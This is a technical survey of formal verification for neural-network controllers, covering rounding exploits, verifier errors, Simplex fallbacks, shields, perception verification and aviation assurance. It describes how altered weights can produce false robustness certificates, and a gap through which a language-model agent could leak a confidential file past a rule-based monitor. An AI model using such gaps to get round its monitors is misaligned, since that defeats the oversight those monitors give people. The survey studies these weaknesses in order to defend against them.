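A proof about a learned controller applies to a mathematical description of the controller, its plant and its task, while the deployed system is a program that runs on a particular chip and moves a particular machine. The proof holds for the deployed system only if the program computes the function in the description, the verifier's result is correct, the plant moves according to its equations, and the specification matches what its author wanted. Researchers have documented problems with all four assumptions.

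### Real numbers and rounded numbers

Most verifiers treat a network's weights, inputs and outputs as real numbers. Computers usually store them in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. The common 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal digits. In this format, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216, because the exact sum needs a 25th binary digit. Subtracting 16,777,216 then gives 0, but subtracting it before adding 1 gives 1. The result of a sum can therefore depend on the order of its terms, which differs between chips and software libraries.

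Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used rounding errors to find counterexamples to proofs by MIPVerify, a verifier that encodes the network as a mixed-integer program. They took images for which MIPVerify had proved that no small change to the pixels could alter the network's classification. They darkened each image until the proof only just succeeded, found the permitted change that brought the network closest to misclassifying it, and then altered pixels at random by up to 0.0000002. They tried 32 images from each of two datasets with five ways of computing the network. In 82 of the 320 cases, the classification changed despite MIPVerify's proof. A fast method of computing convolutions, which has larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82.

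Jia and Rinard deliberately kept these images close to the limit of what MIPVerify could prove. CROWN, a verifier with looser bounds, could not prove robustness for any of the darkened images they gave it, so it made no false claim about them. This suggests that loose bounds might protect a verifier against rounding errors.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested that idea on a certifier that calculates with exact fractions and has itself been formally verified. The certifier computes a number L that limits how fast the lead of the winning class over another class can change with the input. It certifies an image against all changes of size up to ε if, for every other class,

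lead of the winning class > L · ε.

L is usually an overestimate, which leaves some slack. Murray still found false certificates for three ordinarily trained networks, but only for changes of size 0.00000004 to 0.000002, which are too small to matter in practice. He found none at the sizes normally used to test such networks, between 0.14 and 0.3.

Murray got a different result when he altered the weights. In a digit classifier, he added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and cancelled the effect in the next layer. In real arithmetic this changes almost nothing, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images. But near a million, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 1/16 apart, so rounding errors become large compared with the network's scores. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, yet for 24 certified images he found a permitted change that altered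 the classification. Similar alterations to the other two networks gave 204 and 370 such images, and the search may have missed more. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, show more generally that a verifier can be sound for the real-valued network but not for the deployed one, and they found this in every verifier they tested.

Rounding is therefore a minor concern for someone who trained the network themselves, but a serious one for someone who received it from a stranger. Its importance also depends on how the output is used. If the cruise controller's acceleration command is off by a millionth, the car's motion hardly changes, and once someone has bounded the error, a reachability tool can treat it as another small disturbance. ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance system, instead picks the advisory with the lowest score, so a tiny error can change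 the advisory when the two lowest scores are almost equal.

Murray's remedy is a second certifier that also bounds how far rounding can move the outputs for any input within ε, and requires the lead to exceed L · ε by that amount. It rejects every certificate that his search had refuted, and still takes only milliseconds per image. It needs activation functions that floating point computes without rounding, such as ReLU, so it would not work for the quadrotor controller in the closed-loop competition, which uses sigmoid units. Murray checked the theory in the proof assistant Rocq, but the Python program that applies it is unverified.

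Jia and Rinard suggest changing the network instead. If all the weights are multiples of one fixed step size and all the neuron outputs are multiples of another, every exact sum of their products is a multiple of the two step sizes multiplied together. Rounding the computed sum to the nearest such multiple recovers the exact answer, as long as the error is less than half the gap between multiples. A third option is to verify the program code that runs the network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) examines how well automatic software verifiers can do this, after earlier attempts produced mixed results.

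### What counts as a counterexample

Rounding also caused a problem for the organisers of VNN-COMP, the competition for network verifiers. Suppose a network returns its input unchanged, and the specification is that the output never exceeds 1 for inputs between 0 and 1. The network satisfies this specification, but if the judges accept inputs up to 0.0001 outside the range, then 1.00005 is a counterexample. One tool could prove the property, another could refute it, and the judges would have to accept both answers.

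Ladner and colleagues give this as the reason for changing the rules in 2026. A counterexample's input must now satisfy the specification's input constraints exactly. The organisers run the network on that input in a fixed software version, and if the output violates the specification exactly, the counterexample also refutes any other tool's claim of a proof. If the output only comes within 10⁻⁴ of a violation, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets full points, because rounding may have hidden a genuine violation. In that case, the organisers do not penalise tools that reported a proof. They acknowledge that their reference run also uses floating point, so the verdict on a borderline case can still depend on the software they chose.

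### Errors in the verifier

Verifiers are complicated programs and have bugs. Jia and Rinard note that earlier researchers had seen both Reluplex and MIPVerify occasionally give wrong results on large benchmarks. In VNN-COMP 2026, eight of the 13 tools had at least one incorrect result in the main track. This count includes cases where a tool reported a violation without a valid counterexample, so the number of false proofs is unknown. Errors also tend to cluster. For example, 86 of NeuralSAT's 94 incorrect results came from a single benchmark of text classifiers.

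A false proof is hard to notice if nobody knows the right answer. Edoardo Manino designed his benchmark of translated logic formulas so that every answer is known in advance. On the benchmark's 100 cases, CORA gave one incorrect result and SuperSimple gave 14. SoundnessBench instead hides counterexamples where the usual gradient-based search is unlikely to find them. A tool that relies on this search and has a bug in its proof method may then report a proof that a better tool can refute. The α,β-CROWN team proposed SoundnessBench, and their tool's only incorrect result in the main track occurred there.

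Such benchmarks can reveal a bug in a verifier, but they can't confirm that a particular proof is correct. That requires the verifier to output the proof in a form that a much simpler program can check.

The two-neuron network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1, shows what such a proof looks like. To prove that y never reaches 1.1, the verifier splits the problem at x = 0. If x ≥ 0, three facts are available:

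- y − x = 0, because the second neuron is off,
- x ≤ 1, from the input range,
- −y ≤ −1.1, from the assumed violation.

Adding the left sides gives 0 and adding the right sides gives −0.1, so a violation would imply that 0 ≤ −0.1. The other case works the same way with −x in place of x. In general, each fact may first need a multiplier, and Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution. The verifier records its splits and one list of multipliers for each case. The checker confirms that the cases cover everything, then applies the multipliers in each case, adds the results and checks that the sum is a contradiction. It can use exact fractions, and the check doesn't depend on how the verifier found the multipliers.

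In 2022, Omri Isac, Clark Barrett, Min Zhang and Guy Katz added proofs of this kind to the verifier Marabou. On the ACAS Xu networks, they almost always obtained a proof and reported little extra running time. The overhead depends mainly on the number of cases, since the proof needs an entry for each one. Bound propagation should allow something similar. Every permitted choice of α and β gives a valid bound, so a checker would only have to recompute one bound per case, using arithmetic that accounts for rounding, and could skip the search for good values.

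Even a checked proof applies only to the question the verifier received. The first version of VNN-LIB, the competition's specification language, had no precise grammar. Ladner and colleagues report that each team wrote its own program to read it, and that the programs differed subtly in what they accepted. Version 2.0, which most of the 2026 benchmarks used, has a formal grammar and shared software for reading it.

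### A plant that behaves differently

Two tools can give different results and both be correct if they analyse different models. In one closed-loop benchmark, a network controls an inverted pendulum. The pendulum starts between 1.0 and 1.175 radians from upright and may already be falling at up to 0.2 radians per second. It must be between 0 and 1 radian from upright throughout the period from half a second to one second after the start.

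CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved that the network meets the specification when the controller updates its command every 0.05 seconds and holds it in between. The same network violated the specification under immrax's continuous control. A pendulum that started at 1.175 radians, falling at the maximum permitted speed, had not returned to within 1 radian after half a second. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the conflicting results to the different assumptions about control.

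The faster controller fails, probably because it lacks the extra push that comes from holding each command. The network pushes less as the pendulum rises, so when it has to hold a command, it pushes slightly too long and brings the pendulum back a little sooner. The specification leaves so little room that this difference changed the verdict. A real controller also needs time to read its sensors and compute, so neither model describes it exactly. If the property fails under such a small change to the model, an engineer should not rely on the proof without measuring the real delay.

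Engineers can allow for some of this mismatch by including it in the model. The benchmark with a unicycle-like car adds an unknown error w of up to 0.0001 to the car's acceleration, and a proof for every permitted w covers every plant within that margin. The benchmark gives only the range of w. JuliaReach's analysis lets w take any value in that range but assumes it stays constant throughout the run, so its proof does not cover an error that changes over time.

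### A specification that asks for too little

The near-collisions that Bak and Tran found show that ACAS Xu can satisfy many properties about single advisories and still fail to keep aircraft apart. A closed-loop property can also be too weak. In the double-pendulum benchmark, the goal is to keep two linked rods upright. The property for the controller labelled "less robust" requires each rod's angle from upright to stay between −1.7 and 2 radians for one second. Two radians is about 115 degrees, so a rod can hang below the horizontal without violating the property. Two tools proved the property, but this doesn't show that the controller can keep the rods upright.

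The other controller in this benchmark is labelled "more robust", and all three tools that tried it showed that it violates its safety requirement. The verdicts can't be used to compare the two controllers, because each was checked against a different requirement. Both may start with angles and angular velocities as high as 1.3, and the "more robust" one had to keep all of them within 1.5.

Even careful readers can miss that a statement is weak when it is written in logical symbols. Sirman and colleagues first define safety for their antibiotic controller with a formula that says there is some list of doses for which the drug concentration never exceeds the limit. A list of zero doses satisfies this for a patient with no drug in their blood, whatever the controller does. The theorem they then prove is stronger because it concerns the doses the controller chooses. A useful test of any specification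 is to look for an absurd controller that would satisfy it, such as a driving controller that never moves the car.

### A monitor and a fallback

An engineer who can't remove all these gaps can still limit the harm they cause during operation. Lui Sha's Simplex architecture (unrelated to the simplex method for linear programs) combines the learned controller, a simple fallback controller with a safety proof, and a monitor that decides before each command which controller to use.

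Suppose a car is approaching a stationary obstacle at 20 metres per second. The fallback brakes at 5 m/s², so from speed v it needs v²/10 metres to stop, which is 40 metres here. The fallback has to take over before the gap shrinks to 40 metres, because the car keeps moving, and may speed up, until the next decision. If the gap is 41 metres and the network commands an acceleration of 2 m/s² for the next 0.1 seconds, the car covers 2.01 metres and reaches 20.2 m/s. The gap is then 38.99 metres, but the fallback needs 40.80, so it can no longer stop the car in time.

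The monitor therefore has to check one decision ahead and allow a command only if the fallback could still stop the car from any state the command might lead to. For this speed and this command, the gap has to be at least 42.82 metres.

The safety argument is an induction like the one for barrier functions. If the fallback could keep the car safe from its current state, then either the monitor approves a command after which this is still true, or the fallback takes over. The argument requires no proof about the network, but the engineer has to establish the following:

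1. The system starts in a set of states that contains no unsafe state, and the fallback never lets it leave this set.
2. The monitor's prediction includes every state that the plant could reach by the next decision, allowing for sensor errors, delays and disturbances.
3. The monitor and the fallback always finish their calculations in time, and a fault in the learned controller's software cannot stop them.

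A barrier function for the fallback can establish the first condition, and one step of reachability analysis can establish the second. Both checks are much easier than analysing a large network over a long period, because the fallback can be simple and the prediction covers only a fraction of a second.

The monitor makes safety independent of the network, but it may reduce performance. If the network's commands often fail the check, the fallback does most of the driving, and the car may brake unnecessarily. The engineer therefore still has to test how often the monitor intervenes.

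### Shields

A shield also checks the learned controller's actions, but it uses a finite model of the plant and blocks individual actions instead of handing control to one fixed fallback. Roderick Bloem and colleagues introduced shields in 2015, and Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues applied them to reinforcement learning in 2018.

Take a car whose gap to an obstacle is a whole number of cells and whose speed is 0, 1, 2 or 3 cells per step. At each step the controller lowers the speed by 1, keeps it or raises it by 1, and the car then moves forward at the new speed. A gap of 0 or less is a collision. To build the shield, a program starts with all states that are not collisions and repeatedly removes those from which no action is sure to lead to a remaining state:

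- In the first round it removes the states with speed 2 and a gap of 1, and those with speed 3 and a gap of 1 or 2, because the car collides even if it slows down.
- In the second round it removes speed 3 with a gap of 3. Slowing down leads to speed 2 with a gap of 1, which is no longer in the set.
- In the third round it finds nothing to remove and stops.

The shield then permits an action only if it leads to a state that is still in the set. At speed 2 with a gap of 4, it blocks speeding up, which would lead to speed 3 with a gap of 1. The learned controller can still choose to slow down or keep its speed. In every state in the set, the controller has at least one safe action.

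The guarantee applies to the real car only if the finite model includes everything the car can do. If an action can have several outcomes, the shield has to check all of them. The sensors must also place the car in the right cell. If an engineer learned the model with L* and the conformance test missed a transition, the shield could approve an action that leads to a collision.

Shields of this kind enforce only rules about what must never happen. A car that stands still forever satisfies the rule in the example, so the shield does nothing to get it to its destination.

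### Checking assumptions during operation

The braking calculation assumed that the car can brake at 5 m/s². On a wet road it might brake at only 3 m/s², and stopping from 20 m/s would then take 66.7 metres instead of 40. A monitor that switches to the fallback at 43 metres would apply its rule correctly, but the car would still hit the obstacle.

Some assumptions are easy to check while the system runs. A program can test whether the current state lies in the region that a certificate covers, for example whether a drone's roll and pitch are within the certified limits. It can also compare each measured state with the states predicted one step earlier. If the model predicts that a braking car will lose 0.5 m/s in 0.1 seconds, but the car loses only 0.3 m/s, the model is wrong.

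This check detects the wet road only after the car has started to brake, when there may no longer be enough room to stop. The fallback's proof therefore must not depend on the assumption whose failure triggers the fallback. The engineer could calculate stopping distances using a deceleration of 3 m/s² unless another sensor confirms that the road is dry. The car would then keep a larger gap than it usually needs.

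Sensor errors are harder to detect. In the aircraft-taxiing example, the error in the position estimate occasionally exceeded the bound used in the proof. The system cannot detect this from the estimate alone, because a wrong position may look plausible. It needs a second source, such as satellite navigation, and the safety argument then depends on the two sources not failing together.

### What aviation authorities ask for

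Since 2011, aviation manufacturers have been able to replace some software tests with formal proofs under DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software. If a tool's result replaces a required check and nobody verifies that result separately, the manufacturer must also show that the tool is trustworthy. This is a practical reason for verifiers to produce checkable proofs, since a small checker should be much easier to qualify than a large verifier that runs on a graphics processor.

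Learned controllers are difficult to fit into this framework because developers are expected to trace each part of the code to a requirement, and no individual weight in a neural network corresponds to one. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed "learning assurance" to fill this gap, with objectives for the training data, the training process and the finished model. The second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024, covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. It doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, which produced several of the controllers described in earlier sections. In November 2025, EASA published a first regulatory proposal on AI trustworthiness for consultation.

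EASA also studied formal methods in a project with the avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace. Their report, *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance*, published in April 2023, uses the example of a network that estimates how much longer an aircraft component will last. The project looked at whether small changes in the input could cause large changes in the estimate, and whether the estimate moved in the right direction as signs of wear increased. VNN-COMP includes a benchmark from Collins with networks for the same task. In 2026, seven tools settled all 62 of its cases, with 45 proofs and 17 counterexamples. Current verifiers can therefore handle networks of this kind, but a maintenance estimate is far less critical than a flight controller.

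The US Federal Aviation Administration published a roadmap for AI safety assurance in July 2024. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in operation. The distinction matters for proofs because a proof about a set of weights no longer applies once the weights change. The roadmap also recommends introducing AI gradually, starting with less critical uses. It is a plan for developing assurance methods, and manufacturers cannot use it as a certification standard.

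SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, have been working on a joint standard for developing and certifying machine-learning systems, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. It was still a draft in 2025. An existing standard from ASTM International, F3269, describes how a monitor and a fallback can limit the behaviour of a complex function on an aircraft, much as in the Simplex architecture. Under this approach, most of what a manufacturer must show concerns the monitor and the fallback, which conventional software standards can already handle.

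## Can these methods certify large vision, robot and language models?

The first obstacle is the size of these models. The largest network in VNN-COMP 2026 had 138 million parameters, while many language models have billions, and Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem. The second is the lack of a formal specification when the input is an image or an instruction. A rule for the cruise controller can be written in terms of speed and distance because the network receives both as numbers. A camera-based controller receives only pixel values, and nobody knows how to write a formula that identifies exactly the images that show a runway.

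Faster verifiers reduce the first obstacle but not the second. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) lists both among the reasons systems with visual perception are hard to certify. The usual way around the second is to take one image and allow small changes to its pixels, but this covers noise, not a change in lighting or a skid mark on the runway.

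### A model of the camera

The standard test case is TaxiNet, part of an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft near the centreline while it taxis. A camera on the wing takes a picture, a neural network estimates the aircraft's heading and distance from the centreline, and a simple handwritten controller steers. Boeing's network has 24 layers and reads colour images of 360 × 200 pixels, or 216,000 numbers per image.

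The first closed-loop proofs concern a much smaller network for the same task. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) describes this network, which has 32 ReLU neurons. Its input is an 8 × 16 greyscale image, made by dividing each picture into 128 squares and averaging the brightest pixels in each. The runway markings are still visible in this image.

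Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, verified a network that reads images of this kind by putting a second network in front of it. The second network is the generator from a generative adversarial network (GAN), trained to produce images that another network cannot tell from real ones. It turns the aircraft's position, its heading and two further numbers into a runway image. The two further numbers represent other variation, such as where the dashes of the centreline appear. The generator and controller together form one network with four inputs instead of 128, few enough for existing verifiers to handle.

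Katz and colleagues divided the positions and headings into 16,384 cells, bounded the steering angle in each, and worked out which cells the aircraft could reach next. If the aircraft starts anywhere on the runway with a reasonably small heading error, it stays on the runway. In a separate calculation, every run that started on the runway with a heading error of up to 10 degrees reached a region near the centreline within 16 seconds and stayed there.

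These guarantees cover only the images that the generator can produce. The generator learned from 10,000 simulated images of one 200-metre stretch of runway, with no variation in weather or time of day. It produced odd-looking images when the two extra numbers were near the ends of their range, so Katz and colleagues cut the range from ±1 to ±0.8. They then measured how far each training image was from the nearest image the generator could still produce. The distances were mostly small, but a small distance doesn't guarantee that the controller would steer the same way for both images.

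The property is also weaker than Boeing's main requirement, which *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) gives as staying within 1.5 metres of the centreline. The edge of the runway is 10 metres from the centreline.

### Emergency braking and the cost of accuracy

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) replaces the generator's unexplained numbers with physical quantities, such as the lighting, each with a stated range. A proof then covers every combination of conditions within those ranges, even if the conditions change between frames. Its image model for taxiing has 50,000 parameters and reproduces unseen frames slightly better than the original GAN, which has 2.76 million.

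Akinwande and colleagues ran their verifier on a different task, in which a car has to stop before it hits a stationary obstacle. The car starts up to 60 metres away at up to 30 metres per second, and a network estimates the distance from images of 32 × 32 pixels. The starting states are divided into 10,000 cells. The method of *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024), used with an existing GAN for greyscale images, had left 38% of the cells undecided. Their verifier settled all 10,000 in 1,043 hours of GPU time, proving 6,536 safe and finding a failing run in each of the other 3,464.

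We can learn little about the network from most of those failures. Under the benchmark's equations, full braking slows the car by 7.93 metres per second each second, so a car at 30 metres per second needs about 57 metres to stop. By the same calculation, no controller could stop the car in time from about 32% of the starting region.

For colour images, they used their own image model and have settled 82% of the cells so far. They also had to replace the benchmark's distance estimator, which uses attention, the operation at the heart of transformers. Their comparison of three estimators gives an idea of what this choice costs:

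| Distance estimator | Parameters | Cells proved safe in about 10 hours | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 120 | 0.384 m |
| Small, with attention | 112,000 | 55 | 0.383 m |
| Original size, with attention | 1.73 million | 10 | 0.166 m |

The most accurate estimator was by far the hardest to verify. An engineer may therefore have to choose between a more accurate network and one that has been verified, even when the networks are far smaller than any current language model.

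Akinwande and colleagues trained and tested their image models on simulated frames, and they acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects the models to a real camera. More computing time would resolve the remaining cells but would not provide that guarantee.

### Describing the errors instead of the images

Other methods leave images out of the proof and describe only how wrong the network's estimates can be. The analysis by Lin and colleagues, described in an earlier section, did this with a fixed error bound. A fixed bound has to be wide enough for the worst states, even if the network is accurate everywhere else. If the error is at most 0.2 metres near the centreline but can reach 1 metre at the edge of the runway, the verifier has to allow for errors of 1 metre everywhere.

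*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) therefore divides the state space into regions and uses conformal prediction to compute a separate bound for each. A genetic algorithm chooses the regions to make the bounds as tight as possible. But the analysis has to branch when a set of states overlaps several regions, and the method merges branches when there are too many, which makes the result less precise. The bounds hold only with high confidence, so the final guarantee is statistical even though the reachability analysis is rigorous.

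A model checker can also work with error rates. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, ran Boeing's full TaxiNet network on 11,108 labelled images and counted how often it confused one position or heading with another. These were the counts for the heading:

| True heading | Estimated left | Estimated straight | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
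| Left | 2,010 | 91 | 0 |
| Straight | 2,139 | 4,748 | 148 |
| Right | 211 | 744 | 1,017 |

They turned each row into probabilities. When the aircraft points right, for example, the model gives a 51.6% chance of a correct estimate and a 37.7% chance of "straight". Combining these probabilities with finite models of the controller and the aircraft gives a Markov chain, which a model checker can use to compute the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway within a given number of steps. The calculation for 30 steps took less than a tenth of a second. Its difficulty depends on the number of possible estimates, not on the size of the network, so the method would also work for a far larger network.

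The calculation is easy because it rests on strong assumptions. The model treats errors at different steps as independent, so the chance of reading "right" as "straight" five times in a row is 0.377⁵, or about 0.8%. If a shadow on the runway causes the error, it may well persist for all five images, and the true probability could be close to 38%. The model also treats an error as impossible if its entry in the table is zero. By the zero-failure bound from the section on random testing, we can conclude from 2,101 images without this error only that its rate is below about 1 in 700, with 95% confidence. Păsăreanu and colleagues computed confidence intervals for the final probabilities, but they left out transitions they had never observed, and they could not get beyond four steps within two hours.

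They also assume that the images in operation come from the same distribution as the test images. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) shows how badly this assumption can fail for TaxiNet. For one position and heading, the network gave the correct answer 964 times in bright conditions and one particular wrong heading 44 times. In the dark, it gave the correct answer 499 times and the same wrong heading 621 times.

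Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, add a check for such changes. They replace each error rate with an interval and compute the highest probability of failure for any rates within the intervals. They then collect data in the new environment and estimate the probability that its error rates also lie within the intervals. A result might be "with 90% probability the old model covers the new environment, and if it does, at least 99% of runs are safe". If engineers built an aircraft's model only from bright images and then collected data on a dark runway, the first probability should fall to almost zero. They would need that new data to learn that the old safety figure no longer applies.

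### What the controller needs from the network

One can ask how accurate the network needs to be, rather than how accurate it is. Assume-guarantee reasoning divides a system into two parts. Here, the controller and aircraft form the first part, and the camera and network form the second. If the first part is safe whenever an assumption A holds, and the second part always satisfies A, then the whole system is safe. The best A is the weakest assumption, which permits every behaviour of the second part that keeps the system safe.

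In 2003, Jamieson Cobleigh, Dimitra Giannakopoulou and Corina Păsăreanu used L* to learn such assumptions for ordinary software. The unknown language consists of all the sequences of messages from the second part that keep the first part safe. To answer a membership query, a model checker tries one sequence on the first part. An equivalence query takes two checks:

1. The model checker tests whether the first part is safe under the hypothesis. If it isn't, the violating sequence is a counterexample for the learner.
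2. It then tests whether the second part satisfies the hypothesis. If so, the system is safe and learning can stop. If not, the model checker runs the offending sequence on the first part. Either this produces a real violation, or the hypothesis was too strict and the learner corrects it.

Both parts are finite models, so this teacher can answer queries exactly, without conformance testing. L* can also stop early, because any assumption that passes both checks is sufficient.

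The second check cannot be done for TaxiNet, because nobody has a finite model of the camera and everything it might see. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore compute the weakest assumption directly from the controller and a simple model of the aircraft. They let the network's estimates take any value and mark the states in which the aircraft leaves the taxiway or turns by more than 35 degrees. They then work backwards to mark the states from which no estimate could prevent this. For each sequence of estimates, they track all the states the aircraft might be in and forbid the sequence if any of them is marked. The result is a finite automaton that accepts exactly the safe sequences.

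With three positions and three headings, this automaton has seven states, compared with 99 in the model of the controller and aircraft. With 101 positions, it has 301 states, compared with 92,709, and takes 82 seconds to compute. If the aircraft starts on the centreline and points straight ahead, one of the automaton's rules allows the network to report "left of centre, pointing right" forever, because the controller responds by going straight, which is still correct.

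This partly removes the second obstacle. The method derives a specification for the network from a rule about the taxiway, so nobody has to define what a runway looks like. For example, when the aircraft is well to the right of the centreline and pointing right, the network may give any of three estimates, all of which make the controller turn left. Engineers can test the network against this specification on labelled images, and Boeing has used such rules to help work out requirements for the network. But Păsăreanu and colleagues consider it infeasible to prove that the network always meets the specification, because the network is complex and the camera and its surroundings are hard to model.

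The automaton can instead monitor the network's estimates and stop the system at the first forbidden one. Păsăreanu and colleagues confirmed with a model checker that the monitored aircraft never violates either rule in their model. However, the monitor has no access to the aircraft's true position, so it has to forbid every sequence of estimates that might be dangerous. With TaxiNet's measured error rates, the probability that the monitor stops the aircraft approached 1 as the run got longer, and a more accurate version of the network only delayed this. The aircraft therefore still needs a safe way to continue after the monitor stops it.

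### Plans and actions of language-model agents

Both obstacles are more severe for a language model that controls a robot or uses software tools. It is much larger than any network in these experiments, and its instructions are in ordinary language. Learning an automaton from it does not avoid the problem, because only a statistical guarantee would carry over from the automaton to the model, as with the surrogates of Hong and colleagues.

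Checking the model's output is much easier. Suppose a household robot asks a language model for a plan to tidy the kitchen, and a rule forbids the robot to carry a knife into a room with a child in it. The plan is a finite list of steps, and the robot has a map of rooms, objects and people. A program can check each step against the map and reject the plan if any step breaks the rule. The check is the same whether the plan came from a network with a thousand parameters or a trillion.

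RoboGuard, which Zachary Ravichandran and colleagues presented in 2025, works this way. A separate language model, shielded from the user's instructions, turns general safety rules into temporal logic formulas that fit the robot's surroundings. A conventional algorithm then finds a plan that obeys these formulas and stays close to the original plan. In tests that included deliberate attempts to make the robot misbehave, the share of unsafe plans that it carried out fell from 92% to below 2.5%. The formal step guarantees only that the plan satisfies the formulas. If the language model writes a wrong formula, or the map labels a knife as a spoon, a dangerous plan can pass.

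Checks on software agents usually apply to one action at a time, much like a shield. AgentSpec, a rule language that Haoyu Wang, Christopher Poskitt and Jun Sun introduced in 2025, lets developers state which event triggers a rule, which conditions to test and what to do if they hold. Some rules also depend on earlier actions. For example, "Send nothing outside the company after reading a confidential file" needs an automaton with three states: one before the agent reads such a file, one after, and a trap state for violations. The monitor blocks any action that would lead to the trap state.

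If the monitor sees every action and classifies it correctly, no run can break this rule, whatever the language model does. But the monitor would allow an agent to read the confidential file and write its contents into a shared document that outsiders can open, unless the rule's author counted this as sending. The proof covers the agent's permitted actions under one rule and does not verify the language model.

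### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argue that mathematical proof is the only reliable way to control AI that is more capable than people. People could let an untrusted AI search for the proofs, because they would need to trust only the small program that checks them. The AI could also write an ordinary program to do the same job as a neural network, together with a proof about that program, just as an extracted automaton can be deployed in place of the network.

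In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues propose a general framework with three parts: a world model that describes how the AI's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof. The guarantee may be a bound on the probability of harm instead of a promise that harm can never occur. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) took up this idea in Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple designed. The programme aims to build tools that help people and AI systems write world models and specifications for particular applications, and a "gatekeeper" that allows only actions with a suitable proof. A persuasive demonstration would be a controller that runs, for example, part of an electricity grid better than the existing controller does, with a proof that it meets its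 specification under a model the grid's engineers accept.

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) objects that such proofs are about symbols, and that the models behind them only approximate the physical world. No adequate model exists for many of the most serious risks. For instance, nobody could currently prove that a new DNA sequence is harmless to people, because that would take a detailed model of the human body. Even with perfect equations, someone would have to measure the current state of the world in enough detail to apply them. Dickson also doubts that AI will help solve these problems before it becomes dangerous itself.

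Supporters of the approach reply that an over-approximate world model is enough. They point out that engineers already rely on approximate models with safety margins for bridges and aircraft, and that a guarantee with stated assumptions is better than none. They add that the specification can cover one task at a time, so nobody has to define harm in general.

The results for much smaller systems support both sides. The drug controller in an earlier section has a proof for any number of doses, because one equation describes the plant and one inequality expresses the property. An AI that designs many controllers of this kind, each with its own proof, seems realistic. But reachability tools already run into over-approximations too loose to prove anything useful when a system has a dozen state variables. TaxiNet has only two state variables and one camera, yet after working on it since at least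 2020, researchers still have no formal link between their image models and a real runway. Dickson's objection therefore seems right for an AI that acts in the open world and talks to people, because both the model and the specification would have to cover far more than a taxiway.
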